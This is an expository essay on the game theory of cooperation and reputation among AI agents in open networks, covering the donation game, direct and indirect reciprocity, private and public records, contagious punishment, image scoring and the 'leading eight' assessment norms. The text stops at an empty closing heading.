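# Reputation and Cooperation Among AI Agents: Private Experience and Public Records

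## The basic game and what each agent can know

In game theory and evolutionary biology, cooperation means giving something up so that someone else receives a larger benefit. Two parties who both cooperate end up better off than two who both refuse, but each would do better still by taking help and giving none. Much of the research on how cooperation survives this temptation focuses on memory. Under direct reciprocity, individuals help those who have helped them, while under indirect reciprocity, they help those who have a reputation for helping others. Software agents now face the same problem. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of artificial agents on shopping platforms that rate their sellers and on services such as Uber and Airbnb, where both sides review each other. These agents have to maintain a good reputation as well as complete their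 tasks.

An AI agent is a language model with instructions, a memory, tools and credentials. The instructions set its task, the memory carries information from one session to the next, the tools let it send messages or make payments, and the credentials let other systems recognise it. Its owner can replace any one of these and keep the rest, so it is unclear what a reputation should attach to.

A network of agents is open when anyone can enter and no operator vouches for everyone in it. A company that runs twenty agents on its own servers has a closed network. It knows where each agent came from and can switch off one that misbehaves. In an open network, a purchasing agent may receive an offer from a supplier's agent that it has never dealt with, whose owner it cannot identify and which may be gone tomorrow. The purchasing agent has to decide whether to accept the offer from what it knows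 about the other agent's past.

### The donation game

The standard model reduces such dealings to a single decision. A donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a benefit b, where b is larger than c. If the donor refuses, both get nothing. All the examples below use c = 1 and b = 3, as if one agent could spend a dollar's worth of computing time to save another agent three dollars' worth.

In some versions only one player decides. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, draw a donor and a recipient at random from a very large population in every round. In other versions both players decide at once, and each is then donor and recipient together. The first player's payoffs in that case are:

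| | Second player helps | Second player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First player helps | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| First player refuses | b = 3 | 0 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. In either column, refusing earns the first player 1 more than helping, because it saves the cost and doesn't affect what the other player does. The second player faces the same choice, so both refuse and get 0, although each would get 2 if both helped.

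Refusers still do better than helpers in a large population. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) considers a population of N individuals who all meet one another equally often. Of these, i always help and the rest never do. A helper's average payoff is b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c, and a refuser's is bi/(N − 1). With b = 3, c = 1 and 100 individuals, half of them helpers, a helper averages about 0.48 and a refuser about 1.52. If individuals with higher payoffs leave more offspring, or attract more imitators, refusers spread until no helpers remain. The average payoff in the population is (b − c)i/N, so it falls from 2 when everyone helps to 0 when no one does.

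### Meeting again, and being known

Repetition changes the sums. Suppose that after each meeting the same two players meet again with probability w, so that they expect 1/(1 − w) meetings in all. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of direct reciprocity, helps at the first meeting and then copies whatever the partner did last. Two tit-for-tat players help each other every time. A player who always refuses takes b from a tit-for-tat player once and gets nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore holds its ground against constant refusal when

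(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b = 1/3.

At w = 0.99, the two players expect to meet 100 times. If both always help, each expects to earn 200, while a player who refuses to help is helped only once and earns 3.

The probability w is the chance of meeting *the same partner* again. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that an agent is still active in the next round. It also measures how much the future counts, since a payoff one round away is worth δ times the same payoff today. The examples set δ = 0.99. If one fixed pair plays every round, w and δ are equal. In a large network, an agent can stay active for a hundred rounds without meeting the same partner twice, so w can fall below 1/3 as the population grows, even though δ stays at 0.99.

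Indirect reciprocity does without the second meeting. Let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. In Nowak's version a cooperator helps everyone except those whose reputation marks them as refusers. Among such cooperators a fellow cooperator earns b − c per encounter, while a refuser collects b only from partners who have not heard about it. Cooperation resists refusers when

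b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b = 1/3.

If half of all partners know, the refuser averages 1.5 and the cooperator 2. Nowak likens direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money. In indirect reciprocity, an agent helps one party and receives help from another.

The threshold of 1/3 is a minimum because the model's assumptions favor cooperation. The model assumes that any reputation a donor knows is correct. It also assumes that a cooperator who turns away a refuser keeps its good reputation, which is not true under every assessment rule (the rule by which observers turn an action into a reputation). Finally, the use of q assumes that information travels between agents at all. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, a 2024 study of language-model agents that play this game over many generations, states that reputation requires actions that others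 can observe and a way to pass on accurate information about them.

### Who sees what

Knowing an agent's reputation can mean several things. Suppose agent A refuses to help agent B while agent C watches and agent D is elsewhere.

If agents have only their *private history*, each knows only its own past encounters. B has learned something about A, but C gains nothing from having seen the incident, because agents in this case do not learn from other agents' dealings. A can therefore approach C or D as a stranger.

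Under *private assessment*, agents observe what others do to third parties, but each forms and keeps its own opinion. C now has a view of A, which need not match B's, because C may have misread what happened or may think badly of B and regard the refusal as deserved. D saw nothing, so its opinion of A is unchanged.

A *public record* is a single account of A's conduct, or a single reputation derived from it, that B, C and D all see. Theorists usually make the stronger assumption that the reputation itself is shared. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard model, in which a central authority assigns each new reputation and the entire population adopts it.

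Schmid and colleagues represent reputations as a grid, with a row for each observer and a column for each agent observed. Each cell holds a 1 for good or a 0 for bad. A public record makes every row identical, while private assessment lets the rows differ. When agents have only their private history, each row contains information only about the agents that observer has dealt with, so in a large population most of the row is blank.

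Economists sort the same cases by the signals players receive. In his lecture notes *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, Wolitzky (2024) defines public monitoring as the case in which all players see the same signal about past play. His example is firms that choose how much to produce and then observe one market price. Private monitoring is the general case, in which signals may differ, as when each firm sets a price and then sees only its own sales. Private history and private assessment are both forms of private monitoring.

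| State of information | What an agent sees | Can two agents hold different views of a third? | Economists' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private history | Its own encounters | Yes, and most will have no view at all | Private monitoring |
| Private assessment | Its own encounters and some of those between others | Yes, even if both watched the same act | Private monitoring |
| Public record | The one account that everyone sees | Not if the record gives a reputation; possibly if it only lists actions | Public monitoring |

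The last row is easy to misread. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* uses "public" for interactions whose outcome everyone learns. Everyone can learn that A refused B and still disagree about whether A was right to, so a list of actions produces agreement only if all its readers judge by the same rule.

The first two rows are grouped together because when players receive different signals, none of them can be sure what the others believe or how they will respond. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the mathematical difficulty of these games to this lack of common information. Private history and private assessment can also be similar for a single agent. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* describes a simulated player that infers from behaviour what kind of partner it faces, using the same inference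 for its own interactions and for those it only observes. In one simulation, ten players met each other at most once but could observe every interaction, and the inferring players quickly worked out who was selfish and who was altruistic. The two cases still need separate names because they differ in how much data the agent has, and cooperation in a large population depends on that amount.

A public signal can also be wrong. In one of Wolitzky's examples, whose payoffs match those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two players see a common signal, good or bad, after each round. Suppose it is good with probability 0.9 if both helped and 0.5 if only one did. If the players stop helping forever at the first bad signal, neither gains by cheating, but a false alarm ends cooperation after ten rounds on average. At δ = 0.99, their average payoff per round, with later rounds discounted, is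 only about 0.18. If they instead stop helping forever with a probability of about 1.4% after each bad signal, which is just enough to deter cheating, the average rises to 1.75.

More patience does not close the remaining gap to 2, at least while both players respond to each signal in the same way. The gap remains because a bad signal does not show who refused, so the only available punishment falls on both. Wolitzky shows that separate signals about each player remove this limit, because the one who appears to have refused can compensate the other, and sufficiently patient players lose little or nothing. A registry that reports only that a transaction between two agents failed would have the same weakness as the joint signal, however many agents consult it.

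### Stable against copying, stable against calculation

"Stable" cooperation means different things in evolutionary and equilibrium models. In an evolutionary model, individuals carry fixed strategies, and successful strategies spread through offspring or imitation. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it once it is common. In an equilibrium model, players choose their strategies, and a combination of strategies is an equilibrium if no player gains by deviating alone. Glynatsi and colleagues connect the two by requiring slightly more than equilibrium, namely that a tiny minority that behaves differently must earn *strictly* less than everyone else.

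When w is above 1/3 and nobody makes mistakes, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, because no player in a population using it gains by deviating. It is not a strict equilibrium, because a player who helps unconditionally earns just as much as the others. Such players can become common by chance, and players who always refuse can then exploit them. Nowak's condition therefore establishes only that tit-for-tat is stable against constant refusal.

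Universal refusal is stable too. A lone tit-for-tat player among refusers loses 1 at its first meeting with each of them, while they lose nothing. An equilibrium analysis typically allows several outcomes, and Wolitzky remarks that economists sometimes just assume that players coordinate on a cooperative one. An evolutionary model at least gives the share of tit-for-tat players needed at the start for cooperation to spread. With Nowak's payoffs and w = 0.4, a little above the threshold, tit-for-tat earns more than constant refusal only if more than three quarters of the population already play it. At w = 0.99, about one player in 200 is enough.

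AI agents plausibly fit both descriptions. Operators can copy whatever configuration performs well, and an agent may also work out whether deviating would increase its payoff. But an agent may not learn to cooperate even when it has an incentive to. Lin and colleagues placed a single learning agent in a population that followed fixed reputation rules and rewarded it only with its own payoffs from the game. Their method calculates how each action changes the agent's reputation and how that reputation affects the later behaviour of others. The agent learned to treat partners differently according to their standing, and reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. Agents trained with four existing learning methods under the same incentives learned to respond the same way to every partner.

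## Reciprocity from own experience in growing populations

An agent that knows only its own past dealings can reward or punish a partner only when they meet again. If N agents form new random pairs every round, any two agents meet in one round out of N − 1 on average, so each matters less to the other as the population grows. Whether reciprocity based on private history therefore collapses in a large population depends on what an agent does after a partner cheats it and on how agents come to meet.

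### When only the victim retaliates

Suppose both agents in each pair decide at once, and every agent treats each partner separately. It helps a partner until that partner refuses, and then refuses that partner forever. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. An agent that refuses its current partner saves c now and loses b − c every time the two meet again. They meet in any later round with probability 1/(N − 1). With later payoffs discounted by δ as before, the expected loss is

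(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) · (b − c)/(N − 1) = [δ/(1 − δ)] · (b − c)/(N − 1).

Refusing doesn't pay as long as the saving is no larger than the loss:

c ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · (b − c)/(N − 1).

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 198/(N − 1), so cooperation holds up to N = 199. For 10,000 agents, δ must be about 0.9998, so agents must expect to stay active for 5,000 rounds instead of 100. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the general requirement that (1 − δ)N be small, which holds when each pair meets frequently.

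This is the old threshold w > c/b in another form, where w is the probability that two agents meet again. At N = 199, an agent meets any given partner again 0.5 times on average, which corresponds to w = 1/3. At N = 10,000, w is about 1%.

A large population causes this problem only when histories are private. If all agents saw every action and stopped helping anyone who refused without cause, the factor 1/(N − 1) would disappear from the condition, and a δ of 1/3 would be enough in a population of any size.

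### Contagious punishment

An agent that is refused help can do more damage by refusing everyone than by refusing only the partner responsible. In the strategy that Kandori analysed in 1992, each agent helps until any partner refuses it once, then refuses everyone permanently. The strategy works even if agents can't recognise one another.

The first defector and its victim then both refuse their next partners, who refuse theirs, so the number of refusers roughly doubles each round. An agent keeps helping only if its latest partner was also still helping, so the share of helpers is approximately squared each round. In a population of 10,000, about 90% still help ten rounds after the first refusal, 44% after thirteen rounds, and almost none after sixteen.

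The first defector earns 3 from every partner that has not yet switched. At δ = 0.99 it earns about 37 in total, compared with 200 if it had kept cooperating. Contagion thus deters refusal in a population fifty times larger than the one in which retaliation by the victim alone stops working.

For any fixed N, contagion reaches everyone in a finite time, so agents cooperate if δ is close enough to 1. If N grows while δ stays fixed, contagion eventually becomes too slow to deter defection. But contagion time grows only with the logarithm of N, and when both N and δ change, Wolitzky's survey gives the condition for cooperation as (1 − δ) log N approaching zero. At δ = 0.99, a defector would need to exploit others undisturbed for about 109 rounds to gain from defecting, which would take a population of more than 10³² agents.

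The threat also has to be credible. An agent that has just met its first refuser may reason that nearly everyone else is still helping. Refusing its next partner would save it c but speed up the collapse of cooperation, so a patient agent may prefer to keep helping for a while. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this by making the punishment milder. A public random signal occasionally restarts cooperation, just often enough that an agent is indifferent between helping and starting a contagion. Refusing becomes more attractive as more agents refuse, so an agent that has met a refuser strictly prefers to refuse its next partner.

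Cooperation is harder to sustain between buyers and sellers. Refusing to give in the donation game always saves c, but refusing to buy hurts the buyer unless many sellers have already turned dishonest. In a large market, a buyer who has received one bad product has good reason to think that the next seller is honest, so it would lose by refusing. Wolitzky describes a solution by Deb and González-Díaz, in which cheating during a long opening phase has no consequences until the phase ends. A buyer who then sees cheating can believe that it began long ago and has already spread. The proof is valid, but it is hard to imagine market participants coordinating on such a plan without anyone announcing it.

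### Mistakes and agents that never help

Under permanent contagion, one mistaken refusal eventually ends cooperation in the whole population, whereas under a grim trigger applied to each partner separately, it ends only one relationship. If each of 10,000 agents refuses by mistake once in a million encounters, the first mistake occurs after about 100 rounds on average, and cooperation disappears within about sixteen more. If the error rate is one in a thousand, about ten agents refuse by mistake in the first round.

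Ellison's milder version still works with small amounts of noise, because cooperation restarts after each episode. Wolitzky points out that this result holds for a population of fixed size as the error rate falls towards zero. It does not cover a population that grows while the expected number of mistakes per round stays the same.

An agent that never helps is a more serious problem, because it sets off a new contagion after every restart. Ellison warned that a single such player would defeat contagious strategies. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that no other strategy does better in a large anonymous population.

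The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, the game is anonymous. An agent's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action, so agents cannot treat partners differently according to who they are. Second, refusing is "pairwise dominant", meaning that whenever one agent refuses and another helps, the refuser earns more by at least some fixed amount, as in the donation game. Third, some agents always refuse, and their number is uncertain enough that having n of these "bad" agents is almost as likely as having n + 1. This holds in a large population where each agent independently has, say, a 1% chance of being bad.

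Under these assumptions, the average payoff in every equilibrium approaches that of universal refusal as N grows, however close δ is to 1. Better information about past actions doesn't prevent this if agents cannot tell whom they are facing.

The proof compares an ordinary agent with a bad one. Take a population of 10,000 with about 100 bad agents. If one ordinary agent also stops helping, the population behaves exactly as it would with one more bad agent. A strategy that responded sharply to this extra refuser would respond just as sharply to chance variation in the number of bad agents. So on average, the ordinary agent's refusal barely changes how others behave, and it saves the agent c at every encounter. The agent would keep to its strategy only if that strategy already meant refusing nearly all the time.

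Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof also gives a limit for populations of finite size. With the running payoffs and 1% bad agents, ordinary agents in a population of 10,000 can help in at most about 20% of their encounters. For a million agents the limit is about 2%. For 100 agents the formula gives more than 100%, so the proof sets no limit. The limit also doesn't apply if the number of bad agents is predictable enough. For example, if everyone knows that the number is even, a single extra refuser can be detected because it makes the number of refusers odd.

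Agents that recognise their partners can return to a separate grim trigger for each partner. A bad agent then loses its own partners and does no further damage, but the dilution returns, so cooperation again needs a small (1 − δ)N. Wolitzky reports a later theorem with Sugaya that if (1 − δ)N is large and each agent has a small independent chance of always refusing, *every* equilibrium comes close to universal refusal, even among agents that recognise each other. An agent observes one action per round, so it needs on the order of N rounds to monitor N agents. Rewards and punishments that far ahead are worth too little to affect behaviour now.

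The limit of 199 is specific to one strategy and one set of payoffs, but the theorem shows that every strategy based on private history faces a trade-off between patience and population size. This remains true if agents also see the latest actions of a fixed number of randomly chosen agents each round. The trade-off can be avoided if partners can tell each other their opinion of everyone else, because the amount of information they pass on then grows with the population.

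Economists often model very large populations as infinite. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) explains that in such a population, the probability of meeting the same partner again, or anyone whom that partner has met or will meet, is zero. Contagion never gets back to the defector, so agents need some record of their partners' past. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) proposes one such record, a count of past refusals.

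### Population size and meeting again

In all these results, N matters because random pairing makes repeat meetings rarer in a larger population. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) presents a model in which population size and the frequency of repeat meetings can vary separately. In each step, two of n individuals play the donation game, deciding simultaneously. The others watch, and each may misread what happened. Each individual regards every other as good or bad and helps only those it regards as good.

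Besides direct and indirect reciprocity, the model includes generalised reciprocity, in which individuals pass on the treatment they have received. For example, an individual refused by one partner may then treat someone else as bad.

Let w again be the probability that the same pair meets again (Pal and colleagues write it as δ), and let q be the probability of treating someone as good after a refusal. A higher q makes a strategy more forgiving, but too high a value makes refusal profitable. If everyone starts by helping and always rewards help, full cooperation under direct reciprocity is an equilibrium when

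q ≤ 1 − c/(bw).

Under generalised reciprocity the condition is

q ≤ 1 − [c + cw(n − 2)]/[bw + cw(n − 2)].

The population size n appears only in the second condition. The table below lists the highest values of q that allow full cooperation when b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.99. The column for indirect reciprocity assumes that observers misread 1% of actions.

| Population size | Direct | Indirect | Generalised |
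|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.002 |

Pal and colleagues also measured a "cooperation rewarding zone", the set of strategies for which unconditional helping is the best response when everyone else uses the same strategy. For populations of up to 100 and a benefit five times the cost, the zone hardly changed in size as the population grew under direct or indirect reciprocity, but it shrank sharply under generalised reciprocity.

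These results are compatible with the dilution condition. Under random pairing, w stays constant as the population grows only if each agent has proportionally more encounters, so agents must stay active about twice as long when the population doubles. Direct reciprocity can therefore work in a large population, but only if agents meet the same partners again.

An equilibrium may also be hard to reach. Pal and colleagues simulated populations whose members imitate successful strategies and occasionally try new ones. At w = 0.5, only indirect reciprocity led to cooperative strategies. At w = 0.99, direct reciprocity produced more cooperation than indirect reciprocity, while generalised reciprocity still led mostly to refusal. Contagious punishment is related to generalised reciprocity, since in both a refusal by one partner changes how the victim treats others. The simulated strategies react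 to single encounters and do not include a permanent switch to refusal, so they don't test contagious punishment directly. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that a population would arrive at it by imitation.

### Groups that play one common game

In 1988, Boyd and Richerson reached a more pessimistic conclusion about group size for a different game, in which all members of a group play together. For example, each member might decide whether to contribute to something that everyone uses. Reciprocators contribute as long as enough other members did so in the previous round. Boyd and Richerson found that the conditions for such reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups get larger.

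Reciprocity is difficult in groups because withholding a contribution hurts contributors and free riders alike. Reciprocators who tolerate a few free riders let them profit, while those who tolerate none stop contributing as soon as one appears. If 1% of the population never contributes, a random group of 10 has a 90% chance of containing no free riders. The chance falls to 37% for a group of 100 and 0.004% for a group of 1,000.

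Repeated-game theory leads to a similar result. Wolitzky's survey shows that when actions are noisy and rewards and punishments fall on everyone equally, incentives work only if patience increases almost exponentially with group size. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) finds that voluntary provision of a public good is impossible in a large population when some members never contribute, even if particular individuals can receive monetary rewards.

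A thousand agents that trade in pairs do not face this version of the problem, because each can refuse the one partner that cheated it and continue to help the rest. The 1988 result applies to agents that maintain a common resource, such as a shared database. It has little bearing on trade in pairs, where the limit is how rarely partners meet.

### Keeping the same partners

Agents that can choose their partners will often return to those that treated them well, so random pairing is a simplification. If two agents stay together after a successful exchange, they meet again as long as both remain active. If each independently remains active with probability 0.99, the probability w that they meet again is about 0.98, whether the network has a hundred agents or a million.

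Agents who can stay with a partner can usually also leave, which weakens punishment. Pei cites models of voluntary separation by Ghosh and Ray (1996) and by Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009), in which a player who leaves returns to the pool of unmatched players. If each new partner knows nothing about the past and helps at once, a cheat can escape the old partner's refusal to help and earn 3 in every round, while an agent in a cooperative partnership earns only 2.

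Relationships that start slowly remove this advantage. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies pairs that follow a sequence of actions and start again from the beginning whenever their actions differ. Stable cooperation requires a "hazing period", one or more opening rounds in which both refuse. With the payoffs used here and very patient agents, one such round is enough. An agent that cheats as soon as the hazing is over averages 1.5 per round (0, 3, 0, 3 and so on), while one that keeps cooperating earns 2 in every round after the first.

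In Russell and colleagues' model, successful sequences spread through an infinitely large population. More starting points led to sequences with an unnecessarily long hazing period than to the most efficient sequences. Slow starts therefore lower payoffs, including those of honest agents. They also protect cooperation only if partners generally insist on them, since a cheat needs only a steady supply of agents that help strangers immediately.

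In a sparse network, agents meet the same partners repeatedly without having to choose them. If each agent deals only with k neighbours and meets one of them at random each round, k replaces N − 1 in the dilution condition. With the running example's numbers, cooperation then holds for up to 198 neighbours, however large the whole network is. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, note that communities can avoid the collapse caused by bad agents by dividing into smaller groups, though they give up some gains from trade. A purchasing agent, for example, might miss a cheaper supplier outside its group.

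Cooperation depends on the shape of the network as well as the number of neighbours. Wolitzky describes a model by Ali and Miller in which agents meet their neighbours at different times, and an agent that has been cheated then refuses to cooperate with its other neighbours too. If the number of neighbours each agent can have is limited, cooperation is strongest in cliques, where everyone is connected to everyone else. In a clique, the cheat's other partners also meet the victim, so the punishment reaches the cheat sooner.

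Human societies show some evidence of this pattern. Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan modelled the exchange of favours and found that networks able to withstand the loss of a relationship consist of small overlapping cliques. In survey data from Indian villages, which Wolitzky also reports, most pairs of connected people shared at least one other connection, which fits one implication of the model. However, the model assumes that everyone can see whether a favour was done, so the village data are better evidence for the value of close-knit groups than for what agents can achieve using private history alone.

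### Fixed pairs with unreliable information

Partners who meet repeatedly do not always know what the other did. A seller's agent may send a correct file that arrives damaged, and the buyer's agent may take this for cheating. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) tested in a laboratory how people handle such errors. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs, and the strategic form of the game was the same in all three treatments. In one treatment, participants learned what their partner had done, which economists call perfect monitoring. In the other two, the signals were unreliable, with public monitoring in one and private monitoring in the other.

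Participants sustained cooperation in all three treatments, but their strategies were more complex and more lenient when information was unreliable than when it was perfect. Because the pairs were fixed, the experiment shows how people deal with noise but not what they would do in a large population of changing partners.

Leniency helps cooperation last when players sometimes misread each other. Suppose each player misreads a helpful act as a refusal 2% of the time. If both stop helping forever at the first apparent refusal, cooperation lasts about 25 rounds on average. If each waits for two apparent refusals in a row, it lasts more than a thousand rounds. But a partner who understands this strategy can refuse every second round with little risk, earning about 2.5 per round instead of 2.

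Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, nevertheless found that successful strategies were lenient, meaning that they did not retaliate against a first refusal to cooperate, in a related experiment where noise sometimes changed participants' intended actions. In treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium, participants cooperated substantially more than in the others, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. But strategies varied widely in every treatment, which Fudenberg and colleagues take to mean that participants had not fully learned how others were playing.

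## What a shared record must contain to sustain cooperation

A public record can sustain cooperation among agents who never meet again. But even an accurate record that everyone sees can fail to do so. Agents must find it worthwhile to help partners in good standing and to refuse partners in bad standing, since otherwise a bad record has no consequences. Whether they do depends on what the record contains.

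### Image scoring

In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund proposed image scoring, the simplest rule for turning actions into reputations. In its plainest form, an agent gets a good reputation for helping and a bad one for refusing, regardless of the recipient. Donors then help recipients with a good reputation and refuse the others. The record needs to contain only what each agent did, which is called first-order information.

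Suppose agent B has a bad reputation because it refused a recipient without cause. Agent A, whose reputation is good, is now B's donor. Agent C will later be A's donor, and C helps only agents with a good reputation. With b = 3 and c = 1 as before, A does better by helping B. If A refuses, it loses nothing at first but gets a bad reputation, so C refuses A, and A ends up with 0. If A helps, it loses 1 but keeps its good reputation and receives 3 from C, so it ends up with 2.

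If every agent reasons like A, B gets help despite its record. A good reputation then brings no advantage, and no agent has a reason to help. Image scoring works only if agents refuse to help those who have refused others, but refusing leaves an agent worse off.

The problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Glynatsi and colleagues show that helping a given recipient pays only if

[R(help) − R(refuse)] · V > c,

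where R is the probability that the donor has a good reputation after the action, and V is the long-run value of having a good reputation instead of a bad one. Under image scoring, V equals b. A reputation lasts until the agent's next turn as donor, and on average the agent is a recipient once before then. The difference in brackets is the same for every recipient, so an incentive strong enough to make A help good recipients also makes it help bad ones.

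The only solution is to make agents exactly as well off whether they help or refuse. If the record makes no errors, a rule called generous scoring does this by letting an agent that refuses keep a good reputation with probability 1 − c/b, or 2/3 here. Agents then lose nothing by treating good and bad recipients differently, but they also lose nothing by doing something else, so other behaviour can spread by chance.

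According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) and Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when intended help sometimes fails. Suppose that 1% of intended help fails and that donors always refuse recipients with a bad reputation. An agent that fails to help gets a bad reputation, the next donor it meets refuses it and gets a bad reputation too, and so on. The share of agents with a good reputation shrinks by 1% each round, in which every agent acts as donor once, until none are left.

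### Excusing justified refusals

The remedy is to consider whom an agent refused. Sugden used this second-order information in 1986 in the idea of standing, which lets an agent refuse a recipient in bad standing without losing its own good standing. Theorists have since studied several versions. Under *simple standing*, an agent that meets a bad recipient ends up with a good reputation whether it helps or refuses. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) defines a stricter rule, *stern judging*, under which an agent earns a good reputation by helping a good individual or refusing a bad one, and a bad reputation by refusing a good individual or helping a bad one.

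The table gives A's total payoff in the three-agent example under each rule.

| Rule | A refuses B | A helps B |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0 | 2 |
| Simple standing | 3 | 2 |
| Stern judging | 3 | −1 |

Under simple standing, A gains 1 by refusing to help B, which is just the payoff it would lose by helping. Under stern judging, A gains 4 by refusing, because helping B would also lose it C's help. If B were in good standing, A would gain 2 by helping under either rule.

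Both rules also limit the damage from mistakes, because an agent that follows either one earns a good reputation in every encounter, whatever its own or its partner's reputation. If the record assigns the wrong reputation 1% of the time, about 99% of agents are in good standing at any moment. Under image scoring, when donors refuse all bad recipients, the same error rate eventually leaves only half of agents in good standing, and a lower error rate only delays this.

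### The leading eight

In 2004 and 2006, Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable. They considered every rule that labels a donor good or bad based on the donor's action, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation. Each of these has two possible values, which gives eight situations and therefore 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. Behaviour depends only on the two reputations, which gives four situations and 2⁴ = 16 ways to behave. Together they make 4,096 combinations, some of which are identical except that the labels "good" and "bad" are swapped.

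To pass, a combination had to produce almost full cooperation when everyone used it and errors were rare. It also had to be evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare mutant with any of the other 15 ways of behaving earned strictly less. Mutants could not use their own assessment rule, because the whole population shares the record and a single agent cannot change how it works.

The test requires errors. Without them, a cooperative population would contain no bad agents, so a mutant that treated bad agents differently would behave like everyone else. With errors, every situation eventually arises. In the model that Glynatsi and colleagues adopt from Ohtsuki and Iwasa, the record sometimes assigns the opposite of the correct reputation, but everyone sees the same wrong entry. Agents may also fail to help when they intend to.

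Eight combinations passed, and they agree on most points:

| Donor | Recipient | What the donor does | Reputation after helping | Reputation after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Helps | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuses | Depends on the rule | Good |
| Bad | Good | Helps | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

Good agents keep their reputation by helping one another. They lose it if they refuse to help a good recipient, but not if they refuse to help a bad one. A bad agent can regain a good reputation by helping a good recipient once. Glynatsi and colleagues describe human behaviour as largely consistent with these principles, although the evidence is mixed on whether people regard refusing to help a bad agent as justified.

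Three entries in the assessment rule can each take either of two values, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. These entries also determine whether a bad donor helps a bad recipient. It helps only if helping would restore its reputation and refusing would not.

| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | What a bad donor does to a bad recipient |
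|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad | Helps |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | Helps |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | Refuses |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Refuses |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | Refuses |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuses |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuses |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuses |

Only simple standing and stern judging work with second-order information alone. The other six also need the donor's own earlier reputation.

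Glynatsi and colleagues derived the same eight combinations algebraically. When errors are rare, these keep cooperation stable whenever b > c. The derivation also yields sixteen more lenient combinations, in which a bad agent refuses even good recipients and still regains its reputation. These keep cooperation stable only if b > 2c. A good reputation still brings b, but a bad agent saves c by refusing, so a good reputation is worth only b − c. That must exceed c, the cost of helping.

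Errors need not be rare. Let μ be the probability that the record assigns the wrong reputation, e the probability that intended help fails, and m the probability that a refusal passes for help. Simple standing and stern judging are both stable if

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − m)].

If all three probabilities are 10%, b must be at least about 1.54 times c. With b = 3, c = 1 and no other errors, cooperation would remain stable even if the record assigned the wrong reputation almost a third of the time, although only about two thirds of agents would then be in good standing.

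The two rules' shared threshold is surprising because stern judging has done best in many evolutionary simulations. In Pacheco and colleagues' model, for instance, it emerged through selection within and between groups. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that stern judging does well because an agent that deviates from it loses more, as agent A does in the example. They found that L7 was stable under the widest range of conditions. Under this rule, a bad agent stays bad until it meets a good recipient, so a bad reputation lasts longer and a good one is worth more.

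The model can also let agents harm a recipient at some loss to themselves. If good agents harm bad recipients instead of just refusing to help them, a good reputation is worth more, because it prevents harm as well as bringing help. Cooperation can then be stable with a smaller benefit from help, provided that agents don't lose too much by inflicting harm.

All these results assume a single shared label for each agent. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, point out that the stability of cooperation is in question if observers keep separate opinions.

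### How much information standing requires

A registry that already stores every agent's current standing can easily apply any of the leading eight norms. After each encounter, it needs only the donor's action and the current standing of the donor and recipient.

Reconstructing standing from raw actions is much harder. To judge whether A was right to refuse B, an observer must know B's standing at the time, which depends on how B had treated others, whose standing depended on how they had treated others in turn. Clark and colleagues argue that many societies are unlikely to have information that goes back indefinitely. Economists have therefore asked whether agents could cooperate if they saw only a partner's own past actions.

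### Seeing a partner's past actions

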